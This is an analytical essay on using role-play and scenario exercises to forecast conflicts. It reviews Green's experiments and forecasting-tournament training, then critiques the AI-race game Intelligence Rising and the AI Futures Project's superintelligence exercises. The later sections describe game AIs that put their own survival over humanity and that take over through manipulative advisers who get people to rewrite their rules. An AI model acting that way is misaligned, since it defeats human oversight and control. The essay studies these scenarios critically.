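| Steel plant investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
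| Euphrates water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists improved on the new conflicts, to an average of 39%, but the role-players were still more accurate on every one. Game theorists were no more accurate if they had more experience or spent longer on a problem. Before his talks on the subject, Green asked 77 people, including academics, students and conflict managers, how accurate they thought each method would be. They expected game theorists to do better, with a median guess of 50%, compared with 40% for role-play.

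A single role-play was still wrong more than a third of the time, but repeating it made the predictions much more accurate. Green had at least ten groups act out each conflict, and their most common decision matched the real outcome in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in to the artists' demands. Only 4 of the 14 groups chose that outcome, although another 9 chose an option close to it.

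### Putting oneself in the other side's shoes

Leaders are often advised to imagine a conflict from their opponent's point of view, which is easier than gathering a group to act it out. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. Across nine conflicts, the naval students were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

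Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), and the experts did little better than the novices or than guesswork. Experts did improve when they compared the conflict with similar past ones in a structured way. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), experts using this method were right 45% of the time. The method is probably cheaper than role-play, but it needs similar past cases, which are hard to find for an AI crisis.

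A plausible reason why acting out a conflict works so much better than thinking about it is that each side responds to what the other does. Someone working alone has to guess how the union will answer the first offer, then how the managers will react to that answer. If each guess has a 70% chance of being right, the chance of getting four in a row right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. In a role-play, other people supply the replies. They may not reply as the real parties did, but they have their own goals and can be stubborn, take offence or change their minds, which is hard to imagine on someone else's behalf.

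The forecasting researcher George Wright suggested that players also draw on disputes from their own lives, but see their relevance only once they are deep in a role. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a summary of his 2002 commentary on Green's work, presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Both explanations concern how people act toward each other, so neither gives any reason to think that acting out a dispute about AI would help players predict how capable the AI will be.

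### How far to trust the result

Green's 105 role-play forecasts cover only eight conflicts. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, the role-players would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the methods on these conflicts. It is much less certain that role-play would be right about 62% of the time on other conflicts, because the eight were not a random sample.

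The choice of cases could have favoured role-play, because researchers tend to pick conflicts with surprising endings, which ordinary judgement gets wrong. Armstrong checked for this by splitting the original six conflicts into the three easiest to judge unaided and the three hardest. Role-play cut errors by about half in both groups (48% and 50%). Green did a similar check on the eight conflicts, comparing role-play with the game theorists, and found that role-play cut errors by 49% in the easier cases and 45% in the harder ones. These checks are evidence against this bias, but they can't rule out others. For instance, all the cases were conflicts that someone had written about in detail, and these may differ from other conflicts.

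The lists of options are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the result to AI. For six of the eight conflicts, the lists were written after the conflict had ended, so participants chose from three to six options that included something close to what had happened. People in a live crisis don't have such a list, and the real outcome may be one that nobody has thought of. The lists probably inflated the accuracy figures for every method, but all the methods used the same lists, so this doesn't easily explain why role-play was the most accurate.

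Even with a list of options, it wasn't always clear which one was right. Green asked five people to compare the options with what had really happened, and for three conflicts most of them thought that no option fully matched. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. The ranking was the same on this more forgiving measure, with role-play forecasts averaging 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

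The comparison was arguably unfair to game theory, because nothing indicates that the experts built formal models of the conflicts. Green accepts that he may have tested game theorists rather than game theory. This objection doesn't affect the role-players' advantage over people using unaided judgement.

Armstrong's defence of the work deserves some caution because he wasn't neutral. He had supplied most of the role-play data for the 2002 study. With the editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would publish the study if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), a reply to his critics, Green invited supporters of game theory to repeat the study. His 2005 experiment and his 2011 experiment with Armstrong support the original finding, but a replication by sceptics would be more convincing.

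Green scored the decision each group reached but didn't test whether the players became better at predicting other conflicts. Wright asked whether taking part in a role-play improves a person's own forecasts. A student in the nurses' dispute may have helped produce a correct forecast without getting better at forecasting. So although the experiments are good evidence that role-play can inform researchers, they provide hardly any evidence that it trains players.

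### When imagining a future makes it seem likelier

Players in an exercise spend hours imagining one version of the future, and this can change their beliefs even if they learn nothing. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), undergraduates imagined the result of the coming US presidential election. Those who pictured Jimmy Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who pictured Gerald Ford winning, although neither group had new information about the election. Carroll's explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it makes this easier.

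The effect can extend to behaviour. In a 1982 experiment by Larry Gregory and colleagues, homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when later offered it.

Working through detailed scenarios can distort even experts' judgment. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock reported experiments in which he asked experts to consider the possible futures of Canada and Japan, including whether Quebec would leave Canada, and to work through detailed stories of how each future could come about. Afterwards, the experts found too many of the stories likely, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over one. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory, were especially prone to this. Foxes had been the better forecasters in the rest of his research, but here their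 open-mindedness seems to have made their judgments worse, because they could see some merit in every story.

Suppose a workshop asks an official how governments will respond to advanced AI by a certain date. The participants spend an hour on each of four futures, and after each hour the official writes down a probability:

- The main powers sign a binding treaty: 40%
- They make only a voluntary agreement: 35%
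- They hold talks but agree on nothing: 30%
- They hold no talks at all: 25%

The four probabilities add up to 130%, although only one of these futures can happen and each number looks reasonable alone. If the official paid 40p for a ticket worth £1 in the event of a treaty, and bought tickets for the other three futures on the same terms, the four would cost £1.30 and pay back exactly £1. Dividing each probability by 1.3 brings the total to 100% and gives 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%. This removes the contradiction but doesn't make the forecasts accurate, since the official may have inflated some probabilities much more than others.

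An exercise that follows only one future hides the problem. A player who has just acted out a treaty negotiation may put the chance of a treaty at 40% and never write down the chances of the other three futures, so nothing looks wrong.

### Training with real outcomes

To find out whether training improves people's probabilities, researchers need a way to score them. The usual one is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, one takes the probability that the forecaster gave it and subtracts 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't. One then squares the differences and adds them up. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the two possible scores are:

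Event happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

Event doesn't happen: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

The score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.42 by saying so. Claiming certainty would score 0 in the 70% of cases where the event happens and 2 in the rest, for an average of 0.6.

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. More than 2,000 volunteers started the first year. Over the two years, volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. They could revise their probabilities until a question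 closed and could see their Brier scores.

The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course of about 45 minutes. One version, probability training, taught them to start from a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. For example, one question was whether a clash with government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea in the last four months of 2011. Such clashes had happened in about 20% of earlier four-month periods, so 20% was a sensible starting point. The course also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence.

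Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training over four years, during which material was added but the training still took under an hour. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters' scores, depending on the year. In the first year, the untrained group averaged 0.42 and the group with probability training averaged 0.38. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always assigned a 54% probability to the correct answer would score 0.42, and one who always assigned it 56% would score about 0.38. The gain was therefore small, but it was notably consistent for such a short course.

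Experience alone helped less. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had already competed for a year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the untrained veterans did slightly worse than the newcomers. The veterans had all seen real outcomes, which suggests that such feedback may not be enough to improve forecasts. But the average question stayed open for 102 days, so feedback came much more slowly than Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs. Forecasters who revised their answers to each question more often tended to be more accurate, though they may also have been more motivated.

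Everyone in the tournament, trained or not, saw the outcomes, so the experiment can't show how much people learned from them. In the first year, the trained forecasters were already ahead near the start, before they could have learned much from their scores. Some of the training principles therefore seem to work immediately, and the researchers needed the outcomes mainly to detect that effect.

The experiments also needed many questions. The best forecasters began the China Sea question at about 20% and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a very poor 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. Anyone who judged the training by that one event would have concluded that it made people worse at forecasting. People could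 make the same mistake when judging an AI exercise that ends in a single dramatic event.

The first-year results also complicate Tetlock's warning about scenarios. Another group in the tournament received scenario training, which taught them to generate more possible futures and question their assumptions. Their scores were 11% better than the untrained group's, about the same gain as from probability training. In Mellers and colleagues' larger sample, which included people working in teams, probability training came out slightly ahead, but scenario training still beat no training. Unlike Tetlock's earlier experiments, the course warned forecasters not to predict too much change and not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than one. Thinking about several futures seems safe enough when people also check that their probabilities add up correctly.

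### Where AI exercises fit

The findings on role-play and on imagination are more compatible than they seem. Green counted how often each decision came up across many separate groups, while Carroll measured what individuals thought after picturing a single event. The same exercise can have both effects. If ten groups negotiated an AI agreement, researchers might get a fair idea of where talks tend to break down, while each player would remember only one negotiation and overestimate the chance that the real one will go the same way. A participant in one of Green's role-plays had, on average, a 38% chance of experiencing an ending that differed from the real one.

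AI exercises come closest to Green's experiments when a few parties bargain over one decision and the players' agreement settles the result. An example is an emergency rehearsal in which a company and two government agencies must agree on whether to withdraw a dangerous model and who will announce it. Green's results suggest having several groups act this out instead of asking a specialist to predict it. His role-players were mostly students, so if the aim is to forecast the decision, the organisers may not need a serving official in every role. The players do need an accurate account of what each party wants and can do, which is easier to write for a strike than for an unprecedented crisis.

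Longer games, such as Intelligence Rising and the superintelligence exercises of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, combine this kind of bargaining with a story about how the technology develops. Green's method can capture how two teams fail to reach a deal because neither trusts the other to keep it. But players who are told that an AI system becomes uncontrollable in a particular year are more like Carroll's students picturing a Carter victory. If facilitators report that players of Intelligence Rising changed their beliefs about AI, the players may have understood something new, or one future may have become easier for them to imagine.

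Unlike the forecasting tournament, none of these formats gives players a long series of questions with real answers. Organisers could add some by asking players for probabilities on events due within a few months, such as whether a legislature will pass a particular AI bill, and sending them their Brier scores later. This would test players' judgement about those events, but it would take far longer to find out whether they were right about the crisis they had acted out.

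## Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about an AI race

In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and technology companies that are competing to build the most advanced AI. A three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017 that "did not end well" inspired the game, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the centre, took part in the role-play and later developed a game with several colleagues.

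For about two years the game had no fixed rules. Players chose their own roles and tried whatever actions they could think of, and the facilitator decided what happened. The designers began adding rules in 2019 and moved the game online during the pandemic. Most of the evidence comes from the online version, which groups later also played in person, using laptops and phones.

### How a game works

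A game usually has 8 to 12 players and takes about four hours. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play companies, such as Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese firm Tencent. Each round stands for two years, and the players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, says to expect four to six rounds of about half an hour each.

In every round the teams negotiate, and then each team chooses two policy actions. These can be almost anything, from passing a law to hacking a rival or sending in troops. No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the actions together. At least one of a team's actions must be public, but the other can stay secret. Because teams have only two actions, they must set priorities. For example, a government that uses one action to win an election and the other to buy chips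 has none left for AI safety.

Teams also assign their AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which each advance makes the next one possible. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be AGI or a collection of specialised AI services with a similar combined effect.

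Each team has scores for military strength, influence, cyber power and budget. A team wins by safely developing transformative AI, or by getting one score three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety work.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose that in the first round Alphabet assigns three units of research talent to a general language model. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version of the game in which each unit earned the team one die. A 5 or a 6 counts as a success, so each die has a one in three chance. If one success is enough, three dice give Alphabet a chance of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The roll succeeds, and Alphabet receives the bonus printed on the card, one more unit of talent.

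Meanwhile, China secretly tries to hack Alphabet and copy its research. The facilitator compares both sides' cyber power, decides the plan could work and rolls to see whether it does. The roll succeeds, so the facilitator decides whether China gets the whole model or a few useful files, and whether Alphabet notices. The US government has publicly offered more visas to AI researchers, so the facilitator also decides how many will come and which company they'll join. The facilitator then tells the players what the world looks like two years later.

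| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Can Alphabet research a language model yet? | A rule (the technology tree) |
| Does the research succeed? | Dice |
| What does Alphabet gain? | A rule (the bonus on the card) |
| Is the hack possible, and how likely is it to work? | The facilitator's judgement, guided by the cyber scores |
| Does the hack work? | Dice |
| What does China steal? | The facilitator's judgement |
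| How many researchers do the visas attract? | The facilitator's judgement |
| How does the world react? | Mostly the facilitator's judgement |

Somebody has to set the odds of a dice roll, even though dice make the result look impartial. If a facilitator rolls one die for the hack, the chance of at least one success is 33%. With four dice, it is 80%. A player who watches the roll may attribute the result to luck without noticing how much it depended on the number of dice.

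### Patterns from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their review on almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. The three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, had all helped design the game and also co-wrote the review. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, was not a facilitator and led the analysis. The facilitators separately listed their answers to three questions, then met to group the answers.

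They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. For the others they relied mainly on memory, sometimes helped by a report written for the client. They therefore describe their findings with words such as "often" and "in quite a few games", which nobody can now turn into reliable percentages.

The players were also unusual. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

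In most games, the companies raced each other and the governments struggled to keep up. Global stability started at 7 out of 10 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Each government tended to team up with its own country's companies, more closely in China than in the United States. Teams stole each other's research, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying transformative AI. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. Games tended to end better when states began building trust early and agreed on ways to verify compliance.

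A single game is a poor forecast, even if every move in it is believable. In the early version, Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. A game with 40 actions would then contain about four of these. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening in reality would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This is a good reason to look for patterns across many games, as the facilitators did.

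### Nobody chose to wait

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it. Many of these players knew about the risks, and those playing companies had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. The missing records matter less for this finding than for the others, because a facilitator would probably remember a team that waited.

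The rules explain at least part of teams' refusal to wait. Teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn, when little of the game remained in which to use the extra time. A team that waited could lose to a rival that deployed first. If the AI turned out to be unsafe, the players only heard a gloomy ending, whereas a real company's directors would have to live with the result. Real directors do face pressure from rivals and impatient investors, but the finding is much better evidence of what people do on the last turn of this game than of what a company would do. The designers could test how much the ending matters by adding several turns after deployment and seeing whether teams still refuse to wait.

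Some players paused AI development before AGI was within reach. Those games often ended without a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that such caution is less realistic.

The safety roll also makes a race dangerous even when every team is fairly careful. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and one failure is enough to cause a bad ending. If each team has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that two teams are both safe is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and the chance that three are all safe is 34%. The game therefore treats the teams' failures as independent. If real companies all relied on the same safety method, their systems might well succeed or fail together, and an extra company would then add less risk than it does in the game.

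### The pace that turned out to be right

The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality so that players would consider that progress might be quicker than they thought. The faster pace also kept the politics familiar, because few people could convincingly play a president in 2080. By 2024, to the designers' "chagrin", the game's pace had proved more accurate than their median forecasts.

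This is the closest the game has come to validation, but it is a loose check. Because the designers' forecasts were medians, there was a 50% chance that AI would advance faster than they predicted, even if the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated. The game could also be more accurate than the forecasts and still be wrong. If the designers had expected some ability in 2030 but put it in the game at 2024, and it arrived in 2026, the game would be off by two years and the forecast by four. The designers don't give the dates they forecast, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

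Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 tournament in which experts and professional forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do on tests due in 2024 and 2025. The game did better partly because its designers weren't trying to forecast, so they didn't have to stay close to what seemed most likely.

In 2020, Avin and colleagues told players in the debrief after every game that the timeline was sped up and rested on an assumption that might be wrong. This was honest and good practice, but labelling which parts of an exercise are guesses doesn't show players which guesses are good. A player who dismissed the pace as dramatic licence would have dismissed one of the game's more accurate features.

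AI progress has stayed fast, so in late 2026 the sped-up setting still looks better than a slower one. However, a game starting in September 2020 would have completed only three of its two-year turns by now. According to CSER, games often cover 10 to 14 years, so this one would end between 2030 and 2034. Real events have therefore tested the pace of the early rounds, but not the game's most alarming patterns, which come from the last rounds.

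### What the game missed

The designers got the speed of AI progress roughly right but left out some of the companies responsible for it. The company teams were large firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, while start-ups appeared only as occasional surprises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups were in fact building many of the best systems. The designers had partly allowed for this by including Microsoft, which they chose mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. They didn't foresee how important OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would become.

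They also found it hard to simulate the rise of open models, which a company publishes for anyone to download. Meta and the French start-up Mistral were prominent publishers of such models by 2024. Open models could change the game a good deal, because a rival doesn't need to steal a model that is free to download, and an agreement among four teams can't control a system that thousands of people already have.

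By March 2025, the designers had changed the teams. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* describes company teams "like OpenAI or DeepSeek". DeepSeek is a Chinese developer known for its open models, and OpenAI is still among the leading developers in late 2026. This was a sensible correction, but the facilitators had already drawn their lessons from games with the older teams.

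In the early games without fixed rules, the designers had tried adding other kinds of players and found that those who couldn't do advanced AI research or directly regulate it had little effect on the outcome. That seems a reasonable guess about the real world, but the games are weak evidence for it, because the facilitator who decided what those players could achieve already had a view about who mattered.

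### Storylines and events

The game holds an American election every two turns. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, players often abandoned earlier agreements and other states stopped trusting the United States. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had submitted their paper by September 2024, two months before Donald Trump won the presidential election, so they didn't write this with hindsight.

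In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, adding, "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". By then the new administration had shown less interest in AI safety. This only partly fits the storyline, because losing interest in safety is milder than breaking agreements with other countries. A government's attitude in its first few months may also change. Many people who had never played the game also expected a new president to change course, so the match adds little to what they already knew.

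In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. This hadn't happened by late 2026, but that doesn't make the storyline wrong, since it didn't happen in most of the games either and their timeline runs well into the 2030s. The comparison would be informative only if the designers said how likely they think an invasion is by a given date. Their estimate may not be a third, since players can start a war in an afternoon without suffering its consequences.

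Theft is even harder to score. Thefts of models or research secrets were among the most common events in the games, and they often changed who was ahead at the last moment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that no real cyber attack had yet caused a shock comparable to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. But the victim of a successful theft may not notice it or may keep quiet, so the lack of public cases doesn't show that the game exaggerated the danger.

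### Learning from one's own rules

The facilitators say that running the game made them much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, because the players who were falling behind so often attacked. They also came to believe that an agreement letting both democratic and non-democratic states keep their independence is critical, because without one the losing side may think it has nothing left to lose.

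The game's designers wrote the rules that produced this behaviour. They define winning as safely getting transformative AI. A government that sees its rival about to win can attack or accept defeat, and it never has to rebuild its cities in a later turn. The argument that a desperate state might attack is plausible, but it would be just as plausible if nobody had played. The games add some evidence about how readily people resort to force, but only when a designer has told them that second place is a loss.

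Nationalisation is a clearer case of a circular lesson. One recurring pattern the facilitators list is that China can fully nationalise its AI companies while Western governments can't, which often helps China. But when an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator typically made the team pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. These checks may well be realistic, but facilitators who make nationalisation difficult learn nothing new about American politics when it rarely works.

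The finding that governments react too slowly is only partly circular. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. But they didn't force the government players to act late, and most of them still did, even when they knew the subject well. Some of this delay may come from giving players half an hour and two actions to run a superpower. Real governments can work on more than two things in two years, though they are slow for other reasons.

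The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and say they are committed to Western values, but over the years they became more accepting of China winning, provided that Western states kept their independence. This was the most surprising change of view, and it depends on how well players portrayed China. Players tended to play its government as steady and careful about AI safety, and games that China won were often relatively safe. But the players came mainly from Europe and North America, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that they were less comfortable in Chinese roles and that even confident players may not have been accurate. People interested in AI safety may have played China as a government that shared their interest, much as Friedman thought that Americans in the Newport games had played the Japanese side as Americans.

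Players frequently objected that one company could not become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this objection under common misconceptions and compare such a company to the East India Company, although they allow that the players may have been realistic about how markets work. An objection is unlikely to change the game if facilitators can treat it as a failure of imagination. The early debriefs had a better procedure, in which players recorded any rulings they disagreed with, because an insurer or an AI engineer who disputes a ruling may know something that the facilitator doesn't.

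Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say the facilitators' designs and rulings pushed the stories in particular directions. The three facilitators are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly compared notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. Their players were mostly young, well educated and fairly well off.

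### The case for the game as teaching

The designers intended the game mainly for teaching, and much of this criticism matters less for that purpose. Students can learn from a game whose ending is wrong, as long as they don't take the ending as a prediction.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that players become less sure of their plans because other teams keep upsetting them. This is probably the most believable of the lessons, because it doesn't rely on the facilitator's guesses about the technology. A player who assumes that the president will accept a deal gets an answer from another person with different goals. The facilitators also report that players learn how much cybersecurity and computing power matter, and that they better understand why a company or government might behave badly. The lesson about bad behavior seems useful as long as the roles are accurate. The lesson about cybersecurity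 and computing power depends more on the rules, since players will naturally think cybersecurity is important in a game where theft so often decides the result.

CSER says the game should also make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that big changes in players' beliefs are possible, which suggests that it sometimes does. But this aim makes the game's success harder to judge, because merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely, as it did for Carroll's students with an election result. For players who had dismissed rapid AI progress without much thought, the change may have been an improvement, and events since 2020 have so far supported taking it seriously. A player who already expected a catastrophe might have needed to hear the opposite case.

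The evidence about learning so far consists of facilitators' impressions during and just after games, and players' enthusiasm. Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 that most players wanted to play again, which shows that they enjoyed it. CSER says that players fill in surveys before and after the game and promises academic papers "shortly". In 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced a separate study using surveys and interviews, and *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) mentioned further papers to come. No study of what players learned seems to have appeared by December 2026.

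Even a good survey would mostly measure what players believe. To measure skill, researchers could give the same unfamiliar negotiation to players, a month after the game, and to similar people who hadn't played. Judges who didn't know who had played could then compare their performances.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to build their own AI role-plays and share what they learn. If players kept behaving the same way in games built on different assumptions about the technology, it would be harder to attribute their behaviour to the rules of any one game.

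## The AI Futures Project's exercises on superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has an exercise in which one player acts for the AI, whereas in Intelligence Rising dice settle whether a team's AI is safe. The project's exercise starts shortly before superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way), and most games end once somebody has built it.

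The exercises take their starting point from *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* tells a detailed story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down. At publication, the writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

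The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, and the group has run it more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game picks up the story in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen a copy.

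The group starts its games there because it considers this the last moment in the story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before then, and that no company's security is likely to keep China out. The games diverge from there. Sometimes governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. Every game has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war.

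The exercise starts in April 2027, which is four months away as of December 2026, so anyone will soon be able to check its starting point. If the starting point is right, that will count in favour of the group's forecasting, but it won't show that governments would behave as the players did.

### Playing the AI

Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025) describes a game in which Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI. He sat with about a dozen people, including players in the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on.

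Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's goals. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. In other games the AI's goals may be good, bad or mixed. Varying the goals is a sensible way to stop players from assuming they know whether the AI is on their side.

But the designers set the odds here too. If, for example, four of the six faces on a die gave the AI dangerous goals, about two-thirds of games would begin with a dangerous AI. Counting how often the AI betrayed people would then mostly measure the designers' estimate of how likely dangerous goals are.

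The other difficulty is that, as Adler points out, he isn't a superintelligence, and a real one would probably have better plans than his. The facilitator can make up for this by letting the AI's plans succeed more often, but has no way of knowing how much help is enough, so the game could make the AI too weak or too strong.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two versions of the exercise that made different assumptions about governments. In one, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other version, where China was the worried and competent government and also regarded American dominance in AI as unacceptable. Everyone else acted roughly as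 the organisers expect them to.

Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could expect if talks failed. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China would get very little, so it had reason to accept almost any treaty that gave it a share of the future. When China asked for a pause, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk. Even if China did better on safety and put everything into catching up on computing power, its position remained weak.

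Replaying an exercise with a changed assumption is a good way to find an argument like this. If a plan works when Washington proposes it and fails when Beijing does, people can ask what Washington had that Beijing lacked. Here the answer was more computing power and more influence over other countries, and people can examine that explanation without running another exercise.

The two results can't show that this was what decided the games. To begin with, swapping the cautious government changes two things, because the American government in the second game was no longer cautious. There are four combinations, and Kwa's comparison covers two of them:

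| | China acts as expected | China is cautious and competent |
|---|---|---|
| **US acts as expected** | The ordinary exercise | The AIs won |
| **US is cautious and competent** | The humans won | Not in the comparison |

Caution and competence also changed together, so a careful but badly run government might have done no better than an ordinary one. The players were different, and the AI's goals were drawn again. Even if none of these changes mattered and the humans won half of all games, two games would end differently half the time, and a quarter of the time they would have the same results as Kwa's, in the same order.

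Kokotajlo thought China's position in the second game was rough but that its player could have been bolder, and he would like to try again with China pushing for a deal early on. As Kwa notes, the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. To separate the effect of China's position from the effect of one person's play, the organisers would need many people to try the role, as Green did with the roles in his conflicts.

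If humans won eight of ten games with a cautious America and two of ten with a cautious China, luck would be a poor explanation, because a gap at least that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Even then, the result would be evidence only about how people play this game.

Some findings from the second game do not need to be confirmed by repeating it. For example, after missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, Taiwan mattered even more, because most new AI chips come from there. This follows from arithmetic. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, a month's production is 3% of the total. If strikes destroy 70 units, the same production is 10% of what remains. A defence planner can use this finding without believing that anyone will fire the missiles.

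The AI's route to power is much more doubtful. In Kwa's account, AIs can in effect take over by persuasion even before they are better at it than the best humans. Every important player needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the advisers exploit disagreements between people. They may even get people to rewrite the rules that the AI is meant to follow. But Kwa isn't sure that AIs will be as persuasive in reality as they are in the game. A player advised by a supposed superintelligence may give way because the story seems to require it.

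The group wasn't confident about superhuman persuasion either. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, recalls in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team debated whether to include it and ended up weakly predicting that it is possible. He argues that the most charismatic people are rare extremes on a bell curve, so there is no reason to think they have reached a natural limit. He adds that the scenario would turn out much the same without superhuman persuasion. Persuasion seems to have mattered a good deal more in the game Kwa played, so a player could come away most impressed by an assumption that the group was unsure of.

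### The scenario and the exercise feed each other

About 25 exercises informed the writing of *AI 2027*, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. The exercise now starts from the *AI 2027* scenario. Because both mostly reflect the same group's judgement, someone who reads the scenario, plays the game and finds that they fit together may mistake this for agreement between two independent sources.

Players in an early game might steal an AI model, and the writers might find this believable and put a theft in the scenario. Later games would then begin just after the theft. If the players who had lost the model retaliated with cyberattacks, the writers could become more confident that cyberattacks are coming, even though nothing in this sequence involved a real spy or a real company's security.

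The fit between the two does show that the story is coherent. A dozen people with conflicting goals can get from its beginning to something like one of its endings without anybody doing anything absurd. They might have failed if, for instance, the China player had kept finding an obvious move that the writers had missed. But a coherent story can still be unlikely, and any evidence that this one is likely has to come from elsewhere, such as the trends in computing power and AI performance that the writers also used.

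The group could make its exercises less circular by starting some games from scenarios written by people who disagree with it. It already offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. If players who began in a world of slow AI progress and many equal competitors ended up in the same conflicts, that would be more informative than another game beginning in April 2027.

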